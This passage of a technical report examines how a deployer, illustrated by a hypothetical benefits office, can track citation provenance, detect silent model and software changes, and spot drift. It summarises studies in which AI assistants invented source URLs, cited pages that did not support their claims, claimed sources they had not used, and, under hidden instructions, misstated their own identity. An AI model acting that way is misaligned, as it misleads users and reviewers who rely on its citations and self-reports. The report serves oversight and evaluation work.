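Somebody may delete a document after the assistant has cited it, so a check that the document exists can pass today and fail next year. Other outputs never had a usable link, because the software failed to record a step. The term "provenance degradation" covers both problems but, like much of the vocabulary that Rao and colleagues reviewed for NIST, has no settled definition. A workable definition is a fall over time in the share of outputs whose provenance is complete and resolvable and supports what the output says. Each of these three properties needs its own measure. The figures below are invented.

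| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | One week in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Outputs whose record holds every required source, tool result and version | All outputs issued | 2,450 of 2,500 (98%) |
| Resolvability | Citations that lead to the exact text the model received | All citations in the outputs | 5,820 of 6,000 (97%) |
| Support | Cited statements that the cited text backs up | Cited statements checked in a random sample | 184 of 200 (92%) |

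To find the share of outputs that pass all three checks, the office has to run all three on the same random sample.

The number of outputs issued, which serves as a denominator, should come from the claims software. If it came from the log, any output the log missed would be absent from both the numerator and the denominator. An output that states facts without citing anything should count as incomplete, or the assistant could improve its resolvability by citing less. If a checker skips statements whose source will not open, the office should report how many were skipped.

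Appeals arrive months after decisions, so the office should also recheck old citations. If 97% of March's citations resolve in March but only 88% of them still resolve a year later, documents are disappearing. If new citations resolve less often than March's did when they were new, the fault is more likely in the assistant or its search software.

### How the link breaks

Some links never exist because the software did not log a tool call. If the savings calculator returns 6,400 and the call is not logged, a reviewer can see the figure in the refusal but not the balances used to calculate it. Searching for the number afterwards is unreliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks numbers in papers written by AI research agents against the agents' result files, which contained thousands of entries, many with the same value for different quantities.

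Documents also change after the assistant cites them. A link check will catch a deleted document but not an edited one, which still opens normally and may no longer contain the cited rule. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) points out that standard retrieval systems treat their documents as static even though collections change.

Rebuilding the retrieval index can break links to unchanged documents. Search software typically splits documents into passages and gives each an identifier. If a rebuild splits them differently, "passage 412" may now be a different paragraph. The office can avoid this by recording the document's version and the passage's text instead of relying on the index's numbering.

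Links to sources also weaken when a system summarizes summaries. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one AI agent writes a plan, others write one-page notes, and another writes the report from the plan, the notes and a list of verified web addresses. The plan usually has no citations. Annotators compared the report with these materials without needing to open the original web pages. This comparison helps identify which agent introduced a mistake, but a sentence in the report can match a note that misreports its web page.

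AI-written text can then enter the document store and become a source itself. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated, rarely with disclosure. In the benefits office, a caseworker might save the assistant's summary of an interview in the claim file. If the assistant later cites that summary, the link works and the text supports the statement, but the evidence is the system's own earlier output. The office should label such documents when they enter the store and link them to their sources.

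Finally, a file can lose the metadata about its origin as it enters the system. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip provenance credentials from media files. An upload page that compresses claimants' photographs could strip them from every image it receives.

Small loss rates at each link compound across a chain. Suppose that tracing a refusal requires links to the claimant's document, the retrieved passage, the tool result, the system version and the signed decision. If each of these five links is intact 98% of the time and they fail independently, about 90% of chains (0.98⁵) will be complete. Roughly 240 of the office's 2,500 weekly claims would then have a gap. If each link were intact only 95% of the time, about 77% of chains would be complete.

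Failures may not be independent, since one logging outage can break several links at once. The share of complete chains would be 98% if all five links always failed on the same claims, and 90% if no two failed on the same claim. The office should therefore count complete chains instead of multiplying the rates.

### What the tools prove

| Tool | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
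| Content fingerprint | Whether a file is identical to the one the assistant used | What changed, or whether the change matters |
| Stored snapshot with a matching fingerprint | What the text was at the time | That the text was correct or in force |
| W3C PROV record | How the recorded documents, steps and people relate | That the record is true or complete |
| C2PA content credentials | That nobody has altered the signed credentials or the protected parts of the file | That the content is true |

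A snapshot needs a fingerprint recorded at the time, because without one it might be the wrong version.

PROV, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a standard vocabulary for describing provenance. It has three basic elements: entities, such as documents and data; activities, such as a search or a calculation; and agents, meaning the people, organisations or software responsible. In the benefits office, the drafting step (an activity) used rulebook section 12 and the calculator's total (entities) and generated the refusal (another entity), for which a caseworker (an agent) was responsible. With these relations on file, software can trace a refusal back to the entities, activities and agents behind it, or find every refusal that used a repealed rule. PROV only standardises how the history is recorded, so a record can follow the format and still be false.

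The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open specification for attaching provenance to images, video and other media. The basic unit is a manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI, cryptographically bound to the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the specifications. The first is that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials, and the second is that it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" that the protection does not cover.

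Neither claim concerns accuracy. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also notes that C2PA is not built to fact-check content. A payslip with a valid credential can still show the wrong salary if a payroll clerk mistyped it.

A missing credential is hardly evidence of anything because so few files have one. In a July 2026 crawl by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry standards body, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest, according to the council's *C2PA content credentials*.

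### How often AI citations fail

Tests of web-connected AI tools suggest that dead links are a smaller problem than working links to pages that do not support the statements they are cited for. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Between 5% and 18% did not resolve, depending on the model. The researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy meant the page had once existed, and a missing copy suggested that the model had invented the address.

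By this test, 3% to 13% of all cited addresses were invented. OpenAI's research agent had a dead-link rate of 10.1%, and about two-thirds of those links pointed to pages that had once existed. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, all the dead links appeared to be invented. The split between vanished and invented pages is approximate because the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never captured counts as invented.

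Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a link checker to use on their own citations, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The checker could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each cited page opened, covered the right topic and supported the specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. That rate fell when a model was allowed to search more.

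| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Scores on the link and topic checks stayed above 92% throughout, so an office that monitored only those two would have missed the decline. A judge model, which can make mistakes, decided whether pages supported the facts. The researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 manually reviewed judgements.

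Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did considerably better in a larger study. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of the claims: 2.7% contradicted a cited page, 1.4% had conflicting sources, and the retrieved text did not address the other 7.0%. A model checked the claims here too, but human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The researchers did not read cited social media pages, so some of the 7.0% may have had support there. Claims that cited more credible sources were not reliably better supported, so restricting the assistant to trusted documents would not be enough.

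The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, partly because they use different denominators. Onweller and colleagues scored every pairing of a statement with a cited page, so a sentence that cited two pages could fail twice. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked each claim against all the pages the summary cited. An office's support rate could jump if it switched from one method to the other, even if the assistant had not changed.

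For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reported serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers.

Counting citations does not replace checking them. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Results from six chatbots are weak evidence of how citation rate and accuracy relate in general, but they are enough to rule out citation rate as a reliable measure of accuracy. Some of the Gemini models' links were redirects that a person could follow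 but the researchers' software could not, so automated checks may also understate how many links work.

Even when a cited source supports a statement, the model may not have taken the statement from that source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the model again. If the model still gives the original fact, it is drawing on what it learned in training. Across six models, this happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could have a citation. A standard automated test of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding these cases. This is unsurprising, because when the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, the sentence looks the same whichever one the model used. For the benefits office, the danger is that after a rule changes, the assistant may cite the new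 rulebook but state the old limit.

All these tests used public web pages, not a private document store, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting the office's failure rate.

### Do platforms keep content credentials?

Tests on social media show that credentials often fail to produce a label. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist at the online publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. An Indicator audit the previous October had found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts across the same five platforms.

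A label can be missing even when the platform has not stripped the metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which dates the later audit to March 2026, traces many of the gaps to incompatible formats. Instagram appeared to read an older metadata field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, which used a different version of the specification. Meta's own generator did not appear to add C2PA data.

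To find where a credential disappears, a tester has to inspect the file before and after upload. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) used part of this design, recording which signals each test file contained before posting it and checking for labels 24 hours later. The benefits office could send a few files with known credentials through its own upload page and compare them with the stored copies.

### Tracing one refusal

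On 9 April 2026, the benefits office refused a claim because the claimant had savings of 6,400. The letter quoted rulebook section 12: "Savings above 6,000 end entitlement." The claimant appealed, and in July an appeals officer looked up the citation. Section 12 still existed, but its fingerprint had changed and the quoted sentence was gone.

| Finding | How the office establishes it | Exact or judgement? |
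|---|---|---|
| Section 12 exists at the cited address | Open the link | Exact |
| Its fingerprint has changed from 9f3a… to 27bd… | Recompute the fingerprint | Exact |
| The quoted sentence is not in the current text | Search for the words | Exact |
| The snapshot with fingerprint 9f3a… contains the sentence | Search the archived copy | Exact |
| The rule has changed, not just its wording or position | Read both versions | Judgement |
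| The new rule applied to this claim on 9 April | Read the start date and any exceptions for existing claims | Judgement |
| The refusal was wrong | Apply the rule to the claimant's savings | Judgement |

The exact findings are not enough to decide the appeal. Correcting a comma would also have changed the fingerprint, and if the new rule had started on 1 June, the refusal could have been right when the office made it. Here, the amendment raised the limit to 8,000 starting on 1 April, with no exceptions. The office had last rebuilt its retrieval index on 27 March. The assistant had quoted a rule that was no longer in force, and the claimant was entitled.

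This refusal would pass all three provenance measures. Its record is complete, the citation leads to the archived text that the model received, and that text supports the refusal. A judge model that compared the letter with the retrieved passage would probably have passed it too. The check that a cited rule is in force could have caught the error, but only if someone had updated its list of current rules by 9 April.

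Public chatbots make similar mistakes. In a ten-week test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that they sometimes presented outdated rules or numbers as current (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*).

The appeals officer needed the snapshot to tell whether the assistant had quoted an old rule or invented one. The office can also use it to find every refusal since 1 April that relied on the text with fingerprint 9f3a…, and reopen those where the claimant's savings were between 6,000 and 8,000, whether or not the claimant appealed.

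## How can a deployer tell that the model or the software around it has changed?

The benefits office records which model produced each recommendation, but a provider can change a great deal without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are only one of the things that can change.

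| What can change | How it happens | What caseworkers might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further or replaces it | New strengths and new kinds of mistake |
| Numerical precision | The provider rounds the weights to save memory | Different answers on borderline claims |
| Serving software | The provider installs a new program to run the model | Different answers on borderline claims, or cut-off ones |
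| Routing | Requests go to a different group of servers | Worse answers on some claims than on others |
| Effort setting | The model does less reasoning before it answers | Faster answers, more mistakes on hard claims |
| Instructions | Somebody edits the standing text that accompanies every request | A change in length, tone or caution |
| Memory handling | The software drops earlier parts of a long task | Repetition, or a forgotten document |
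| Retrieval | Somebody rebuilds the index or changes the search | Citations to different rules and documents |

Changing only the serving software can greatly affect a model's answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on six serving programs, keeping the weights, hardware and settings the same. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, one model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with another. That gap of 16.6 percentage points was the largest among 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the median was about 3 points. Results from the two programs disagreed on 27% of the problems, so the gap in scores understates how much the answers differed. A model builds its answer on what it has already written, so a rounding difference that changes one early word can lead to a different conclusion.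 The models were small, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a large commercial service would vary.

Instructions are the easiest part of an AI system to change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents that year in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

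### What version pinning covers

Version pinning means requesting one fixed release of a model, usually by a name that includes a date, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An alias such as "gpt-5" points to whichever release the provider currently chooses. A deployer that uses an alias can get a different model overnight, so pinning is a sensible first precaution.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a release that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which release each alias pointed to. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while documenting ten releases under it.

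Pinning fixes at most the model's weights, so the provider can still change the routing, the serving software or the filters that block certain content. The release name in a response is only the provider's statement, and none of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety evaluation. Stronger pinning is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a fingerprint of its contents, so a customer can check that a later run uses the same files.

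The same release can behave differently depending on who sells it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that is absent from OpenAI's own API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. Sellers also withdraw releases at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. The benefits office needs to know when its own supplier will retire the release it uses.

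A deployer may not learn of a change from release notes. Eight of the nine companies published them, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing releases. One person scored the companies from public documents and a co-author checked the evidence, so some of these counts depend on judgement. Six of the nine had contract terms that restricted, or might restrict, benchmarking. An office that plans to test its supplier's service regularly should therefore get written permission.

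### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made some answers from its Claude models worse. Pinning the model version would not have prevented these bugs.

The first bug began on 5 August. It sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, the ability to take in a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Customers who bought the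 model through Amazon or Google were much less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service.

The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

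The third bug came from an attempted repair. To save time, some servers used a shortcut to find the most probable next tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but a workaround from December 2024 happened to hide this. In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the underlying problem and removed the workaround. The servers then sometimes failed to consider the most probable token. This could depend on which operations had run just before, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports that fitted the bug.

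Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers do spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because their results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating late in the month because complaints kept increasing. When they jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's load-balancing change. Specific examples from users helped engineers separate the three bugs.

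Averages make this kind of fault hard to see, even when it doubles the error rate for the claims it affects. Suppose the benefits office's assistant normally gives a wrong recommendation on 8% of claims, but on 16% of those that reach a faulty server. If 0.8% of claims are misrouted, the overall error rate rises to 8.06%. Even if 16% are misrouted, it rises only to 9.3%, a rise too small for the senior caseworker's 100 weekly checks to distinguish from chance.

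Anthropic corrected the routing, replaced the shortcut with an exact method and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live system. Tests run outside the live system could not have caught the misrouting, because it happened only in live traffic.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

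The next spring, the problem was in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a company that used the same models in its own software would not have seen the problem.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and most users kept the new default, but some complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

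On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

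On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

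Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first attributed the complaints to deliberate, announced changes, and that many users felt dismissed. The head of one security firm said its staff had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan does not explain how they measured it, so the figure is weak evidence of the size of the decline. The technical explanation comes from Anthropic alone, but it confirms that users were right to think something had changed.

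Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the instructions. It will keep changes that might reduce the model's abilities at limited scale for a time (a soak period) before releasing them gradually.

The benefits office could use its caseworkers' comments in the same way. A comment that the assistant "has been odd since Tuesday" is hard to investigate by itself, but if it includes a case identifier, the office can look up the exact time, version and sources and compare them with its dated list of changes.

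### Testing the service from outside

A deployer can also test the model service directly, but asking the model what it is does not work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could name their family and developer but gave reliable details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually changed even the name they gave.

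In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Between the two releases, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because it had stopped writing out its reasoning even when prompted to.

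These figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version almost everything composite. They saw this as a change in behaviour, with no evidence of lost ability. They also objected that the study marked code as failing if the model had added other text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

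The revised study added composite numbers and still found a large drop. However, it included numbers that a model could recognise as composite by dividing by 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30. This probably explains much of why the March model seemed fairly competent in the revised study but seemed to be guessing in their test. An office that compares two versions has the same problem, because the result can depend heavily on the test cases it chooses.

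The critics agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's abilities are intact. Willison (2023), who also doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, thought the lack of release notes might matter more. OpenAI had at least labelled the March and June releases, so the study did not need to detect a hidden change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for changes that nobody has labelled. The tester sends about 25 prompts to a service, roughly ten times each, and later does the same again. (The first batch can also come from a trusted copy of the model.) The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes:

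average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If nothing has changed, answers from different batches should be as similar as answers from the same batch, and the result will be close to zero. A permutation test checks whether a higher result could be due to chance. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as the real batches did.

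The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% on models that the researchers had deliberately altered. They then compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with the weights that Meta had published, and 11 of the services differed. Cai and colleagues got weaker results with smaller models, where the test detected rounding of the weights to 8 bits less than 20% of the time. With larger models, its detection rate fell when only some of the answers came from the altered version.

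### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper signal. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities behind each token, typically for the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the arithmetic can depend on which other requests the server is handling. The tester therefore repeats the request and compares averages from two periods:

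*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of candidates, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of candidate *i* in the first and second periods. If a candidate is missing from a response, the method uses the lowest log probability in that response. The following numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.40 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
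| "I" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.59 | 0.09 |

The average difference is *S* = 0.10. Suppose each period has ten responses. The permutation test shuffles all 20 into two random groups of ten, computes *S* again and repeats this 1,000 times. If four of the shuffles give 0.10 or more, the *p*-value is 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some altered by as little as a single step of further training. The table compares the results by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

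| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

Log probability tracking is clearly cheaper, but it may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because the intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably.

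The team then tracked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable. The threshold was strict, so the method could have missed smaller changes, and nobody confirmed those it flagged. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, although one of the two that replied, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

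Many deployers cannot use this method because their provider does not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 164 of the 710 services the team could reach (23%) returned them.

Hourly tracking would also have been a poor way to catch Anthropic's misrouting in its early weeks. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, a day's 24 requests would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. One unusual response would hardly have changed the day's average.

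### Tests that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that does not need log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. With the randomness setting at zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input produces different ones on different runs. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which only one of those tokens appears.

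To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then samples each one 50 times to record its normal mix of answers, and later sends it three more times to check for a change. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match by luck a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would give many false alarms. The method therefore combines five prompts, because all five would give matching answers by luck in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

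On deliberately altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days, the team found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method does not work on every service, since the team found no border inputs for 22% of the 131 services it searched.

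Log probabilities and border inputs can reveal that a service differs from its own past, but not that it was serving the wrong model from the start. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed an October 2026 test for providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each response is, meaning how improbable its tokens are:

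*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different randomness settings and default instructions, which tend to shift all the scores together. The method removes most of this shift by finding the randomness setting that centres the scores on zero. It then counts the responses with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if the count is higher than a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

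The test used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in total, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that ran the advertised model. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the responses, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, which in one set-up it caught no more than 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the responses. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so the benefits office could use it only if its assistant ran on an open-weight model.

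### Why a detected change may be harmless

A sensitive test will also detect changes that make no difference to claimants. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (*R*² = 0.39) between their measure of difference and accuracy on programming tasks. Some pairs of services wrote quite different answers but had similar accuracy. A change can even improve accuracy. When Pape and colleagues switched one small model from the reference program to another, its score on difficult science questions rose from 35.9% to 38.9%.

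A test of the model service can also find nothing while the product gets worse. The Claude Code changes didn't affect the API, so none of these tests would have detected them through it. The benefits office should therefore send a fixed set of test claims through the whole assistant every week, including the search, the instructions and the savings calculator. An alarm from one of the cheaper tests is a reason to run the test claims straight away. If the answers are as good as before, the office can record the date in its list of changes and carry on.

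Ideally, a deployer would hear about changes beforehand. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its abilities, update its documentation when its behaviour drifts measurably, and disclose any change to components such as instructions, filters, retrieval or routing. A deployer could ask for similar notices in its contract, though the proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

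### Making a planned change

When the office knows a new version is coming, it can test that version before claimants are affected. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend writing down what the application requires, grouping test cases by type of risk, and holding back the release if any group falls short. For example, the office might require every refusal to state a ground and 95% of recommendations on disability claims to be correct. It would then hold back a version that fell short on disability claims, even if that version did well on easy claims.

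In the paper's own small trial, researchers ran 25 programming prompts by hand three to five times on several Claude models. Security-related functions were mostly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed after a change of model. One function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests a silent change as the cause, but with so few runs the failure could have been chance.

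The office should run the old and new versions on the same cases, such as 400 past claims with known answers, and compare the results case by case.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 352 | 16 |
| **Old version wrong** | 24 | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but the new version gets 16 claims wrong that the old one got right, which researchers call negative flips. If 12 of the 16 come from self-employed claimants, the new version may be a bad choice for that group despite its higher overall accuracy. The improvement is also uncertain. Only one version was right on 40 of the claims, and on 24 of those it was the new one. If the two versions were equally accurate, a result at least this favorable to the new version would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

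To make the comparison fairer, the office should run the old version twice, because some answers will change through random variation alone. If the second run gets 10 claims wrong that the first got right, 16 such errors from the new version are less worrying. The known answers should also come from reviewers who had not seen the old version's recommendations. Otherwise, the new version may be marked wrong where it corrects the old version's mistakes.

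If the new version passes, the office can give it a small, random share of real claims. A 5% share is 125 claims a week, little more than the senior caseworker's weekly sample, so one week can reveal only a serious fault. Even after four weeks, if the true override rate is 8%, the measured rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.6% to 10.4%. As Anthropic found in 2025, releasing to small groups first achieves little if the measurements are too noisy. The trial should also include unusual conditions, such as a claim left open overnight, because the Claude Code memory bug appeared only after a session had been idle.

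The office should also be able to undo a change. To do this, it should keep the old model release, instructions, retrieval index and other software together, and practise restoring them before the new version goes live. This works only while the provider still offers the old release. Changing one component at a time makes it easier to know what to reverse. Restoring the old version does not correct letters the office has already sent, but the office can use the version fields in its records to find the claims that need another look.

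Once the new version handles all claims, the office should record a new baseline, because override rates and review times may settle at different levels. It should avoid changing the judge model in the same weeks. New baselines can also hide a slow decline. If the error rate rises by one percentage point with each of five successive versions, no single change will look alarming, but the assistant will be five points worse than the version the office approved. The office should therefore keep the original test claims and minimum scores, and update the answers only when the benefit rules change.

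## How is drift detected, and when does it matter?

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between its inputs and the correct answers. Drift matters to the benefits office when it makes decisions worse. Most drift detectors can't show whether decisions have become worse, because they compare current data with the baseline without using correct answers.

| What changes | Common names | Example in the benefits office |
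|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Data drift, covariate shift | A factory closes and more laid-off workers apply, but the right decision on any given claim stays the same |
| How often each outcome occurs | Label shift | An advice centre that used to discourage hopeless claims closes, so more people apply who don't qualify |
| The relation between inputs and correct answers | Concept drift | The savings limit rises from 6,000 to 8,000 |

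The change in the savings limit is the hardest to detect. Suppose 4% of claimants have savings between 6,000 and 8,000 and meet every other condition. The new limit makes them entitled, but the assistant still recommends refusing them if it keeps searching the old rulebook, as in the refusal traced earlier. The error rate then rises from 8% to 12%, while every comparison of inputs or outputs with the baseline looks normal.

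Real changes often combine more than one type of drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They argue that alarms should distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, whatever their type.

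### The population stability index

Banks commonly check for changes in their borrowers with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases in a set of categories:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

The table works it out for two possible changes in the office's mix of claims.

| Claim type | Baseline share | Smaller change | Adds to PSI | Larger change | Adds to PSI |
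|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 30% | 0.102 |
| Disability | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.063** | | **0.241** |

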